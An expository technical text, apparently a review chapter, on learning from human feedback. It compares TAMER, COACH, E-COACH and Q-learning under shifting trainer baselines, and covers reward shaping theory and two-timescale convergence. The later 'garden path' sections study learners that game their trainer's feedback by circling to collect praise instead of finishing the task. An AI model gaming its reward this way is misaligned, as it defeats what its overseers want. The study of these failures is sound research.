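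A one-step delay is enough to stop the alternation in this example because the trainer still has A in mind when B comes up, just as when the learner tries B while A is the habit. People in the dog study used earlier behavior as their baseline, which suggests that a human trainer would be less likely to cause endless switching than a program calculating the exact advantage from the learner's current policy. Automatic signals can have moving baselines too. Bahrpeyma notes that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

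The outcome also depends on whether a satisfied trainer says nothing or gives a little praise. The general TAMER algorithm skips the update when feedback is 0, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be content. If the learner in the example skipped these updates, its estimate for B would stay at 0.3 while it repeated B. Successive tries of A would bring A's estimate to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.35, and it would stay above B's from then on.

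This suits trainers who stop giving feedback when they have finished training. When people taught TAMER to play Tetris, most of them stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play any further. Most of the programs therefore kept the same policy from the sixth game on.

A small positive reward can do more harm than no reward, because TAMER counts it as a sample and lowers its prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues partly attribute the TurtleBot's behavior to TAMER not treating a reward of zero as special, which is a little misleading because the published algorithm ignores zeros. The problem is instead that TAMER has no fixed boundary between encouragement and discouragement, so a reward of 1 can discourage a robot that predicted 4. Small rewards are also realistic, since trainers' praise slowly faded in Ho and colleagues' longer experiment.

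### Learning from old feedback

Many learners store feedback and train on it repeatedly, which mixes scores from even more policies. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) combines TAMER with a deep neural network. Its learner keeps all its feedback and regularly trains on random samples of it, on the assumption that every score comes from one hidden function of the state and the action. If the trainer's baseline has moved, the learner averages an early score for a beginner's best effort with a late score for an expert's routine action.

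Deep TAMER nevertheless learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people, and often better than its own trainer, after 15 minutes of feedback. But Bowling may be a favorable case. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined feedback from 50 people who each guided learners in Bowling and two longer games, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People often gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play at different times, though this was less obvious in Bowling. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the learner to head for the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency, but fatigue or lapses of attention could also explain it.

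Their remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave within the same five seconds. Each five-second window contains 10 short clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score counts as better, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. A second model then learns to predict these preferences. In the three-action example, this would mean comparing scores within one row of the feedback table, where A always scores 0.4 higher than B.

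For the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than fitting the raw scores. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the five-second limit, which supports the idea that scores given at different times are hard to compare. Across all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in the treasure hunt.

The comparison also works less well in a real game than in the example. The clips in a window may show different situations, and each situation can have its own baseline. When the baselines differ, subtracting one score from another doesn't remove them. Ji and Chen also tested the method only after people had stopped giving feedback, when the learner continued training with the fixed model. They did not test whether it prevents switching while a trainer is still reacting to the learner.

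Arumugam and colleagues took a different approach in their neural-network version of COACH. The learner stores the probability with which it chose each action. When it reuses the feedback, it multiplies the update by the action's current probability divided by the stored one. If it once chose an action 80% of the time and now chooses it 20% of the time, the old feedback counts a quarter as much. This weakens old praise for an abandoned action but cannot turn it into criticism. In the three-action example, B's old score of +0.6 would shrink but stay positive, while a trainer who saw B now that A is the habit would give −0.4.

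The same researchers also tried to teach Deep TAMER to walk around the edge of a room in Minecraft. It sometimes looped between turning left and turning right. They blame the way Deep TAMER assigns credit, though the loop resembles the alternation between A and B. Each piece of feedback covers a stretch of recent behavior, so praise for a left turn can also reward the right turn just before it. In some runs, Deep TAMER also lost what it had learned and never recovered it. Two of the researchers did all the training, and they ran the walking task three times per method, so it's hard to say how common either problem is.

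### A trainer who only withdraws praise

Both solutions to the alternation rely on the trainer criticizing B once A is the habit, or at least no longer praising it. Some trainers may simply praise an action less as the learner masters it. Here is a second hypothetical trainer, who gives

f(a) = q(a)(1 − π(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a, and q(a) is the task reward. There are two actions, with q(A) = 1 and q(B) = 0.4. The trainer again wants the learner always to take A.

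If the learner always takes A, it earns 0 for A and would earn 0.4 for B. If it always takes B, it earns 0 for B and would earn 1 for A. Neither action is a fixed point on its own, because each earns less than the other once the learner settles on it.

The only balance is a mixture in which both actions earn the same. If p is the probability of A, this requires

1 − p = 0.4p, so p = 5/7.

The learner would take the right action about 71% of the time and the wrong one about 29%, for an average task reward of about 0.83. A greedy learner cannot maintain this mixture, because it puts all its probability on one action at a time.

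A trainer who gives the exact advantage for the same two actions would give 0.6(1 − p) for A and −0.6p for B. Praise for A still fades to 0 as the learner masters it, as it did with the previous trainer. But when A is the habit, B gets −0.6 from the exact-advantage trainer and +0.4 from the previous one. Fading praise is harmless to a learner that compares the two actions under the same policy, as long as the alternative gets lower feedback.

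Trying B while A is the habit therefore makes things worse with this trainer, since the learner gets 0.4 for it. Adding up the feedback doesn't reliably help either. Suppose a greedy learner adds up feedback with a step size of 0.5 and has a total of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Three tries of B bring its total to 0.6, and B becomes the habit. One try of A then adds 0.5 to A's total, and A becomes the habit again. The switching continues as long as the learner keeps trying the other action.

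The result is different for a softmax learner that adds up small amounts of feedback from a trainer who knows its exact probabilities. The learner takes A with probability p and receives 1 − p each time, so its total for A grows in proportion to p(1 − p), while its total for B grows in proportion to 0.4p(1 − p). A's total grows 2.5 times as fast as B's, and the learner slowly approaches always taking A. This happens only because it takes A more often and so receives A's small rewards more often. A rule that corrects for how often the learner takes each action, as the basic form of COACH does, moves toward the 5/7 mixture instead.

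The dog study gives some reason to think people behave more like the first trainer. The degrading group scolded the dog for its first mediocre step, which the second trainer would have praised. But that was a single step, right after an obvious decline. A trainer used to a good dog might react differently to an occasional lapse.

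## Three learning rules in one grid world

A program can calculate the exact advantage because it can read the learner's policy, which a human trainer can only estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues wrote such a program and used it to train Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on the same small task. They also tested two simpler kinds of feedback.

### The task, the feedback and the rules

The grid is a larger version of the one in the dog study, eight cells wide and five high. The learner starts in one corner and has to reach the other end of the same row, where it gets a reward of +5. Each of the six cells in between gives −1. The best route goes around them in nine steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that route is worth 4.61, while walking straight through them is worth −1.14. Standing still forever is worth 0, which is better than walking straight through.

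MacGlashan and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- Task feedback is the task reward itself: +5 at the goal, −1 for a penalty cell and 0 for anything else.
- Action feedback gives +5 at the goal, +1 for a step that matches an optimal policy, −1 for a penalty cell and 0 for anything else.
- Improvement feedback is the advantage A^π(s,a) of each step under the learner's current policy, calculated from the task rewards.

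Only improvement feedback depends on the policy.

Q-learning used a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the best of a handful of settings that the researchers tried. It always took the action with the highest value and broke ties at random. TAMER also had a learning rate of 0.2, but it was ε-greedy, with ε = 0.2. COACH stored a preference θ(s,a) for each action in each state and chose by softmax with a temperature of 1. After each step it made the update

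θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s),

with α = 0.05. Here ∇π(a|s) is the gradient, which shows how the probability of the chosen action responds to a small change in each preference.

The researchers ran every combination of rule and feedback 99 times, cut off any episode at 1,000 steps, and plotted the median number of steps to the goal.

### Results

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
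| Task | Learns the task | Can fail | Poor at first setting, reasonable after a change |
| Action | Fails | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still fail after 100 episodes | Very poor for about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improve | Best |

COACH struggled with task feedback because of λ, a setting that controls how much of each score goes to earlier actions. At λ = 0, only the latest action gets credit, so the learner can learn to step onto the goal but not to take the eight steps leading up to it. At λ = 0.9, COACH learned reasonably well, though more slowly than Q-learning. Q-learning failed with action feedback because it could collect a higher total score by circling than by reaching the goal.

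With improvement feedback, COACH did well even at λ = 0. The advantage already includes an action's future consequences, so there is no later reward to pass back.

The median leaves out much of what happened to the other two. With 99 runs, the median is the 50th result in order, so 49 runs could fail completely without changing it. TAMER's median suddenly came close to COACH's after about 10 episodes, but 29% of TAMER's runs hit the 1,000-step limit in all 100 episodes.

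It is tempting to blame those runs on TAMER reading feedback as a level. But the update that MacGlashan and colleagues print for TAMER in this simulation is

R_H(s,a) ← R_H(s,a) + αf,

where R_H(s,a) is the predicted feedback. This is a running sum, so it reads feedback as a change. Small praise could never lower a number under this rule, although that is exactly what the same researchers describe TAMER doing on the TurtleBot. Either the formula is a misprint or the simulation used a different rule from the robot. In the second case, the 29% says nothing about averaging.

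A sum can also fail for another reason, at least in principle. Suppose the learner's habit in some cell is worth 0.9, a better move is worth 1, and the other two moves are worth 0. If its random tries cover all four moves equally, the learner takes its habit 85% of the time and each other move 5% of the time. The policy's average value is then 0.815, so the habit has an advantage of +0.085 and the better move has an advantage of +0.185. But the learner takes the habit 17 times as often, so the habit's total grows about eight times as fast. The habit's advantage is positive only because the random tries pull the average below 0.9. This failure can happen only if the program counted random tries as part of the policy when it calculated the advantage, which the researchers don't specify.

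### Why a shared baseline cancels in COACH

COACH comes from the policy gradient, a formula for how a learner's expected reward changes as its parameters change. Let ρ be the expected discounted task reward from the start. Then

∇ρ = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a),

where d^π(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with later visits counting less. The formula tells the learner to shift probability toward actions with higher values.

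The learner can't try every action at once, so it estimates the inner sum from the actions it takes. It takes action a with probability π(a|s), so the update divides by π(a|s) to correct for that. The update in state s, averaged over its choices, is then α Σ_a ∇π(a|s) f(s,a), which has the right form if f equals Q^π.

Now suppose the trainer subtracts some number v(s) from every score in that state. The average update changes by

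−α v(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = −α v(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = −α v(s) ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. A baseline that applies equally to all actions therefore has no average effect. The advantage is the special case v(s) = V^π(s).

The delivery cart shows this in numbers. Its early policy goes left 60% of the time, middle 30% and right 10%, and the exits are worth 2, 5 and 7.2. For a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, COACH's average change to each preference works out as

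α π(a|s) (f(a) − f̄),

where f̄ is the average feedback under the policy. If the trainer gives the raw action values, f̄ is 3.42, and the average changes are −0.85α for left, +0.47α for middle and +0.38α for right. If the trainer gives advantages, f̄ is 0 and the changes are the same. Adding 100 to every score would also leave them the same.

Individual updates do differ. After going left, the cart raises its preference for left by 0.8α if the score is 2, and lowers it by 0.57α if the score is −1.42. With raw scores, the preference for left falls overall only because the cart also goes middle and right and scores higher there. A badly chosen baseline makes learning noisier, but the updates still go in the right direction on average.

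A trainer's rising standards don't disrupt COACH the way they disrupt a value-based learner, because COACH never compares scores recorded under different baselines. It uses each score once, to shift probability among the actions available at that moment, and the baseline at that moment cancels out.

The cancellation depends on the details of the algorithm. For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a faster variant that adds feedback directly to the preference for the chosen action. In a simple softmax policy, the preference for action a then changes by απ(a|s)f(a) on average. When the feedback equals the exact advantage, this matches the policy gradient because f̄ is 0. But this variant needs feedback with the correct zero point. If the trainer adds one point to all feedback, each preference gains an extra απ(a|s), so the most likely action gains the most.

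The softmax version has its own weakness, which is that feedback barely changes its preference for an action it already takes almost every time. When the learner takes action a, the preference for a changes by α(1 − π(a|s))f, so if it already takes a 99% of the time, a score of −1 lowers the preference by only 0.01α. This could be another reason COACH sometimes got stuck on one action in Minecraft, besides the mapping from images that Arumugam and colleagues suspected. Deep COACH, their neural-network version, includes a term that keeps the probabilities spread out, which makes it easier for feedback to change the leading action.

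Arumugam and colleagues also made Deep COACH always take the most probable action. They accepted this departure from the theory because trainers find it hard to interpret a learner that picks actions at random. Without variation in the actions, the baseline's effects on the updates cannot cancel out.

### E-COACH and the missing discount

Ishaan Shah, David Halpern and colleagues, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, wanted an algorithm that would work whether the trainer gives task rewards, marks actions as right or wrong, or gives advantages. They changed COACH into E-COACH, or episodic COACH. After each step t of an episode it makes two updates:

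e ← e + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γ^t e f.

The quantity e is an eligibility trace, a running record of the actions so far that lets a new score change the preferences for all of them. It starts at 0 in every episode.

With task rewards, the proof is mostly regrouping terms. E-COACH credits each reward to every earlier action in the episode, so each action accumulates the discounted rewards that follow it. That total is a sample of Q^π(s,a), so E-COACH follows the policy gradient. Earlier results show that such methods converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat place that is not a peak.

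For right-or-wrong feedback, Shah and colleagues prove a more general theorem. If every policy optimal for the feedback is also optimal for the task, then a policy close to optimal for the feedback is close to optimal for the task. The loss is at most Wδ, where δ measures how far the learned policy is from an optimal one and W is the largest possible size of the task value at the start. The theorem assumes that E-COACH gets close to a policy optimal for the feedback, which convergence to a local optimum doesn't guarantee.

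With advantage feedback, the trace credits each action with its own advantage plus noise, even though the learner adds up advantages that already account for later rewards. The average advantage of a policy's own actions is always 0, so the feedback an action collects from later steps averages to 0.

All three proofs assume the policy is constant when averaging over an episode. The printed algorithm updates θ after every step, so the equations are exact only if the learner instead applies its updates at the end of the episode. With a small learning rate, the difference should be small.

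Shah and colleagues criticize the original COACH for omitting the discount factor γ^t, which they argue makes it behave as if γ were 1 and give too much weight to distant rewards. In their example, the learner starts in the middle of five states. Going left is worth about 4 when γ is near 0 and 14 when γ is near 1, while going right is always worth about 10. These values fit rewards of 4 and then 10 on the left, in which case the better direction changes at γ = 0.6, where 4 + 10γ = 10. A learner without discounting goes left even when γ is 0.5 and right is better.

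The example is weaker evidence against COACH than it appears, because the designer can set λ, which controls how quickly credit fades, equal to γ. With both at 0.5, going left gets credit for 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and COACH correctly prefers right. COACH would still not give less weight to states that the learner reaches late. That matters when one set of parameters controls behavior in many states, because the learner must then trade them off. In a table with separate preferences for each state, it mainly affects how fast each state's preferences change. For advantage feedback with λ = 0, the trainer has already done the discounting, so the criticism does not undermine COACH's good result in the 2017 grid.

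### A grid where Q-learning succeeded

Shah and colleagues then compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a 10 × 10 grid. They ran each learner 10 times for 150 episodes, again with a limit of 1,000 steps, and plotted the average reward. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with task rewards and advantages.

Unlike the 2017 formula, their version of TAMER corrects a prediction toward each score. The action with the highest advantage isn't always optimal, although they assumed it was when they reasoned that this version might cope with advantages. If the cart pushes at the gate only half the time, going right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and going middle is worth 5, so middle has the highest advantage, even though right would be best once the cart had learned to push. Choosing the action with the highest advantage improves any policy that isn't yet optimal,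 but reaching the optimal policy may take several rounds, with fresh advantages each time.

Q-learning's success may not contradict the 14% failure rate. If each run had a 14% chance of failing, ten runs would all succeed about 22% of the time. The later study also trained for 50 more episodes and used a different grid.

Exploration is another possible explanation. In the 2017 experiment, Q-learning made no random tries except to break ties. Shah and colleagues don't give their exploration settings, but they built their grid with *simple rl*, a software library that Abel (2019) introduced. The library's Q-learning agent has parameters for ε, the type of exploration and annealing (gradually lowering a setting during training), but Abel doesn't list their default values. Their Q-learner probably made random tries, but neither paper confirms this.

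Random tries would matter a great deal here, though neither paper explains why. Like the cart, a greedy learner gets exactly zero for its highest-valued action, however good or bad its policy is, because the value of the state equals the value of that action. The 2017 Q-learner could get a nonzero score only where two or more actions were still tied.

In the start corner, this feedback can trap the learner permanently. At first all stored values are 0 and the learner wanders at random, entering penalty cells much more often than it finds the goal. Suppose the value of this random policy in the corner is −5. If the learner walks into the wall and stays put, its feedback is 0 + 0.99 × (−5) − (−5) = +0.05. This positive feedback is correct, since standing still is better than wandering at random. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value for walking into the wall becomes 0.01, which is now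 the highest in that cell. From then on the learner walks into the wall every time and gets feedback of 0. The stored value shrinks by 0.2% per step but never reaches the 0 stored for going up, so this episode and every later one run out with the learner still in the corner.

Two of the four moves in that corner run into a wall, so this trap should have caught far more than 14% of the runs. The actual program probably differed from this reading of the printed rules, perhaps in how it evaluated a policy with tied actions, so the 14% is hard to trace to any single mechanism. The result is good evidence that Q-learning can fail with advantage feedback, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen with ordinary exploration.

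### Advantages from a frozen policy

Advantage feedback is not harmful to Q-learning as such. This follows from writing out the definition, although neither grid study makes the argument. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

A^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)].

The last two terms have the form of potential-based reward shaping. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to make a task easier to learn, and the potential-based kind adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any bounded function of the state. Bahrpeyma sets out Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that a fixed potential leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The learner gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The later step is discounted by an extra factor of γ, so the two cancel. Along any path, only −Φ of the starting state remains,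 and no policy can change that. In tasks that end, the potential must also be 0 at the end.

If the trainer calculates every advantage for one frozen policy π, the feedback is the task reward plus shaping with Φ = V^π. A value function is 0 once the task is over, so the condition at the end holds too. Q-learning with the same discount factor and enough exploration then converges to

Q*(s,a) − V^π(s),

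where Q* is the action value under the best policy. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking is correct.

Under the cart's early policy, going right has an advantage of +3.78, and pushing at the gate has an advantage of 10 − 8 = +2. Q-learning gives the right exit a value of 3.78 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.58. This equals the exit's discounted reward of 9 minus 3.42, the early policy's value where the cart chooses its direction. Q-learning learns the best policy even though the trainer only compares actions with the mediocre early policy.

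The problem arises when the policy changes but old estimates stay in the table, as happens when the cart alternates between right and middle. A good action ranks below a worse one when the baseline has risen by more than the difference between their values. If the cart learns to go right and push every time, the baseline at the fork rises by 5.58, from 3.42 to 9, while the value of right is only 4 higher than that of middle.

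The same definition shows which policies a learner could settle on. Since the advantages of a policy's own actions average 0 in every state, the total future feedback for taking a and then following π is A^π(s,a). A policy is therefore a fixed point exactly when no action has a positive advantage, which is true only of optimal policies. With exact advantage feedback, a finite task always has a fixed point, and every fixed point is a policy the trainer wants, whatever the learner's own discount factor. The remaining question is whether the learner reaches a fixed point and stays there.

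### Potentials that move during training

Shaping theory has an extension that looks as though it might answer this. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential may change at every step, provided that the extra reward is

γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where k counts the steps. Each state's potential still cancels, because the learner gains and loses the same version of it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

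Advantage feedback doesn't fit that form. At step k, the trainer uses the current policy's value function V_k for both states, giving γV_k(s′) − V_k(s). One step later the learner loses V_{k+1}(s′), which may differ from the V_k(s′) that it gained. Adding up a whole episode leaves, on top of the task reward and the constant −V_0(s_0),

Σ_{k≥1} γ^k [V_{k−1}(s_k) − V_k(s_k)].

Each term is negative when the latest update has raised the value of the learner's current state. The learner is therefore penalized for improving, and the penalty is largest in the states where it is improving fastest.

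A trainer could avoid this by judging the next state according to the policy the learner will have when it gets there, though that might not be enough. Bahrpeyma warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own policy or estimates, the simple guarantee for the original task no longer follows. The learner's current actions may influence its future potential, so the potential isn't just a schedule that changes independently of the learner. The theorem also covers only which policies are optimal, not whether a given algorithm will find them.

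Researchers have been too optimistic about time-varying potentials before. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for turning any reward into such a potential. A later study showed that the method could change the optimal policy.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest result for a potential that changes with the learner. Its potential is the learner's current estimate of a state's value multiplied by a number η, recalculated during training. The paper proves convergence to correctly ranked values when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005. Advantage feedback subtracts the full value of the state, which corresponds roughly to η = 1.

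A task with one action, one step and a reward of 10 shows what can happen outside that range. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the new estimate is 10 − η × old. Starting from 0:

| η | Successive estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … settling at 6.67 |
| 1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, … |
| 2 | 10, −10, 30, −50, … |

At η = 1 the estimate oscillates forever. But a learning rate α below 1 shrinks each correction, and the estimate in this task then settles whenever α(1 + η) < 2. This may help explain why Adamczyk and colleagues found that much larger values of η work in practice. On 40 Atari games, where the learning rate was tiny, the best overall setting was around η = 2. With η tuned for each game, scores rose by more than 10% on 21 games and fell on 6.

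This is encouraging for small learning rates, but unlike a trainer's baseline, the one here is computed from the learner's own stored estimates. If the estimate for an action shrinks, the baseline shrinks too, and the two converge at an intermediate value. A trainer who calculates the true advantage keeps a high baseline for a good policy, however low the learner's estimates fall.

### Would a smaller learning rate be enough?

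Shah and colleagues recognized that Q-learning's policy and its feedback have to converge together. They conjectured that carefully annealing the learning rate could achieve this, and cited Konda and Borkar's 1999 work on actor-critic methods.

That work belongs to the theory of two timescales, in which a learner updates one set of numbers quickly and another slowly. The slow numbers are almost constant by comparison, so the fast ones have time to catch up with them. In *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), for example, the action values change quickly and the policy changes slowly, so the values are always close to correct for the current policy. The method converges to the best policy, but the result covers only fixed rewards. In *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan, Chen and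 colleagues (2026) proved convergence for a broad class of two-timescale methods when the data come from one continuous stream of experience, as they do for most learners. Their main application is a method for estimating values, and they don't consider feedback that depends on the policy.

An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, come closer, because their learner's costs depend on how a whole population behaves. The learner updates its action values at one rate and its estimate of the population at another. The ratio of these rates determines whether it reaches an equilibrium where no individual gains by changing alone or the policy that is best for the population as a whole. For the self-driving cars that learn to yield, the equilibrium would earn 5 and the best policy 10. Exact advantage feedback doesn't have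 this problem because all its fixed points are optimal, but other kinds of feedback could.

None of these results settles the conjecture. Annealing alone can't stop a greedy learner from switching between actions if it makes no random tries. In the earlier alternation between A and B, every score was 0, and the higher estimate kept shrinking until it fell below the other. If the learning rates fall slowly enough to meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions, the estimates still approach 0, so the switches become less frequent but never end. Annealing slows the changes in the estimates, but a greedy policy still switches completely from one action to the other when the order of their estimates changes.

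The result is different for a softmax learner, whose policy changes gradually with its estimates. If the two actions differ by 0.4 in task reward and the learner picks the better one with probability p, the trainer gives 0.4(1 − p) for the better action and −0.4p for the other. These scores differ by 0.4 for every p, so estimates that match the current feedback must also differ by 0.4. There is therefore only one equilibrium, the same one a softmax learner would reach with plain task rewards. At a temperature of 0.1, the learner takes the better action about 98% of the time in this equilibrium. Linearizing the average updates around it shows that small disturbances die out if the learning rate is low enough.

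So the conjecture holds in the simplest case when the policy is smooth and the learner keeps trying both actions. With many states, each estimate also affects the estimates for the states before it, so errors from an old baseline can spread. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for that case.

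## The garden path: a dog that profits from walking in circles

Suppose a dog has learned to follow the path to its house, but one step from the door it turns back through the garden and starts again. Its policy may not have changed, even though its trainer may think it keeps forgetting the task. If the praise for walking the path outweighs the scolding for crossing the garden, a learner that adds up future feedback does best by turning back on every lap.

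### The feedback that makes a loop pay

Ho and colleagues found that most people give feedback of this kind. In their first experiment in 2015, the yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left, and the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house at the top right. The other four tiles were garden. Each of 39 trainers watched 24 single moves, covering every possible step from every tile, and rated them from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). The instructions presented each move as coming from a different dog, so trainers had no earlier behavior to use as a baseline.

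The researchers then added up each person's ratings along a six-step loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. The first three steps follow the path, the next two go through the garden, and the last returns to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, which means the loop was a positive cycle for them.

Two groups of 17 trainers made up most of the sample. One group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The second group praised almost any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house, so a dog could keep earning praise by walking back and forth. Misunderstanding explains little of this, since only five people in the second group failed to mention the house when they described the task.

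In the 2019 analysis by Ho and colleagues, 35 of the 39 trainers also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is roughly what it gets from the loop, to nothing at all.

In the second 2015 experiment, the same loop on the final day earned +0.67 on average and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. After seven perfect days in the longer experiment, it earned +0.19, not distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps had tapered by then, so in this case feedback that depended on the learner's progress made the loop less profitable.

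A trainer who gave exact advantages for one fixed policy would not create this loop. Without discounting, the tile values cancel over a full circuit, as in potential-based shaping. Only the task reward is left, and it is negative for a detour through the garden.

### Adding up a lap

Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for each correct step and for leaving the garden, 1 for entering the house, and −0.5 for anything else. These hypothetical numbers match the labels for praise, treats and scolding on the trainers' scale. The dog is on the last path tile, next to the house.

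| Step | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 | −1 |
| Left, out of the garden | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Up | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, to the last path tile | +0.5 | +1 |

The dog has gained 1 and is back where it began, and it can still collect the reward for entering the house. Without discounting, another lap is always worth taking first, so the dog never goes in. A shorter, four-step loop (down, left, up, right) also gains 1.

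Discounting changes this because the scolding comes first and the praise later. The next table compares entering the house at once with circling forever.

| Discount factor | Enter the house | Six-step loop | Four-step loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.52 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 15.99 | 24.62 |

The dog does better by going in when the discount factor is below about 0.83. At 0.99, circling is worth many times more than going in. Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy at 0.99 for each trainer's actual ratings, and for 38 of the 39 trainers, that policy had the dog walk in circles.

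A low discount factor doesn't help when the trainer praises every step onto the path. Halfway up the left side, stepping up and stepping down both earn 0.5, so a dog that considers only the next score can't tell which way to go.

Harsher punishment may not be enough either. If the trainer gives −1, the lowest score on the scale, for entering the garden, the dog still earns −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5 for each four-step loop. Reducing praise for the intermediate steps works better. In simulations, Ho and colleagues used a trainer who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backward. All six of their learning algorithms eventually learned the task from this trainer.

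### Positive circuits and short-sighted learners

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. They re-examined feedback from 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave mostly reward.

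*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the later and fuller article, examines learners that take future praise into account. For the car task, Knox and Stone built a fixed model of each of 19 trainers' feedback and trained new learners on these models. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 ended with the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. These learners also collected more predicted praise than learners with a discount factor of 0.

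At a discount factor of 1, the learners did well at first, for varying lengths of time, and then quickly became as bad as possible. The feedback model was fixed throughout, though to someone watching it would look as if the learner had lost a skill or the trainer had changed the rules. The policy changed once, when the learner discovered the more rewarding behavior, and the circling that followed didn't require any further change.

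The 19 trainers had originally taught short-sighted learners, and they might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), although each group had only 7 to 10 people. Afterwards, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive cycle. Even half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward had created one.

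These results support short-sighted learning, as in TAMER, which sets the discount factor to 0. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the right action everywhere, because the learner does not work out how to reach a distant goal.

### When finishing ends the praise

The problem is worse in tasks that end at the goal, because finishing cuts off all further praise. This explains why Q-learning failed with action feedback in the grid world of MacGlashan and colleagues, where a correct step earned +1 and reaching the goal earned +5. Next to the goal, a learner could step back for 0, step forward again for +1, and repeat. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.99, that is worth

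0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … ≈ 49.7,

almost ten times the reward for finishing. Stepping back and forth stays more profitable at any discount factor above about 0.905.

Q-learning's convergence under right-or-wrong scores relies on the task never ending. Once the goal ends the task, acting correctly also ends the income.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this penalty by making the task continuing. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and its learning algorithm treated this as an ordinary step. In the dog example, going to the house would then earn 2.5 every four steps, compared with 1 for the four-step loop, so finishing would be the best way to collect praise.

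In the live maze experiment with 107 people, success no longer depended much on the discount factor as long as it was below 1. Far-sighted learners were better at finding a new route, however. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route for learners that had mastered the maze, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

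The remedy works less well if a loop earns as much per step as finishing does. For example, if the trainer gave 0.5 for every step onto the path and only 0.5 for entering the house, a dog in the continuing task could earn just as much by pacing back and forth as by going inside.

The other limit is that the learner must be able to update its estimates for the whole maze. Knox and Stone also tested a learner that mostly updated the cells near its current position, as many practical algorithms do. It did much worse in the continuing task (p = 0.0001). They suspect that praise made nearby cells look attractive while distant cells, including those near the goal, kept their initial value of 0.

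### From circling to switching

The dog's circling can turn into policy oscillation if the trainer reacts to it. When the trainer withdraws praise or punishes the dog for circling, the loop's estimated value falls and the dog changes its behavior. If the trainer then returns to the old feedback, circling becomes rewarding again.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the four-step loop is worth 2.09 and entering the house is worth 1, so the dog circles. Suppose the trainer responds by cutting the 0.5 rewards to 0.2. The loop is now worth −0.04, and once the dog's estimates reflect this, it goes into the house. Pleased with this, the trainer restores the 0.5 rewards, and the dog goes back to circling.

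Neither behavior is a fixed point with this trainer. When the dog circles, the trainer's feedback makes going home the better choice, and when the dog goes home, the feedback makes circling better. The switching would stop if the trainer kept the smaller rewards below about 0.35 after the dog began to behave well. The trainer can't withdraw praise only from the loop, because the loop and the correct route share steps.

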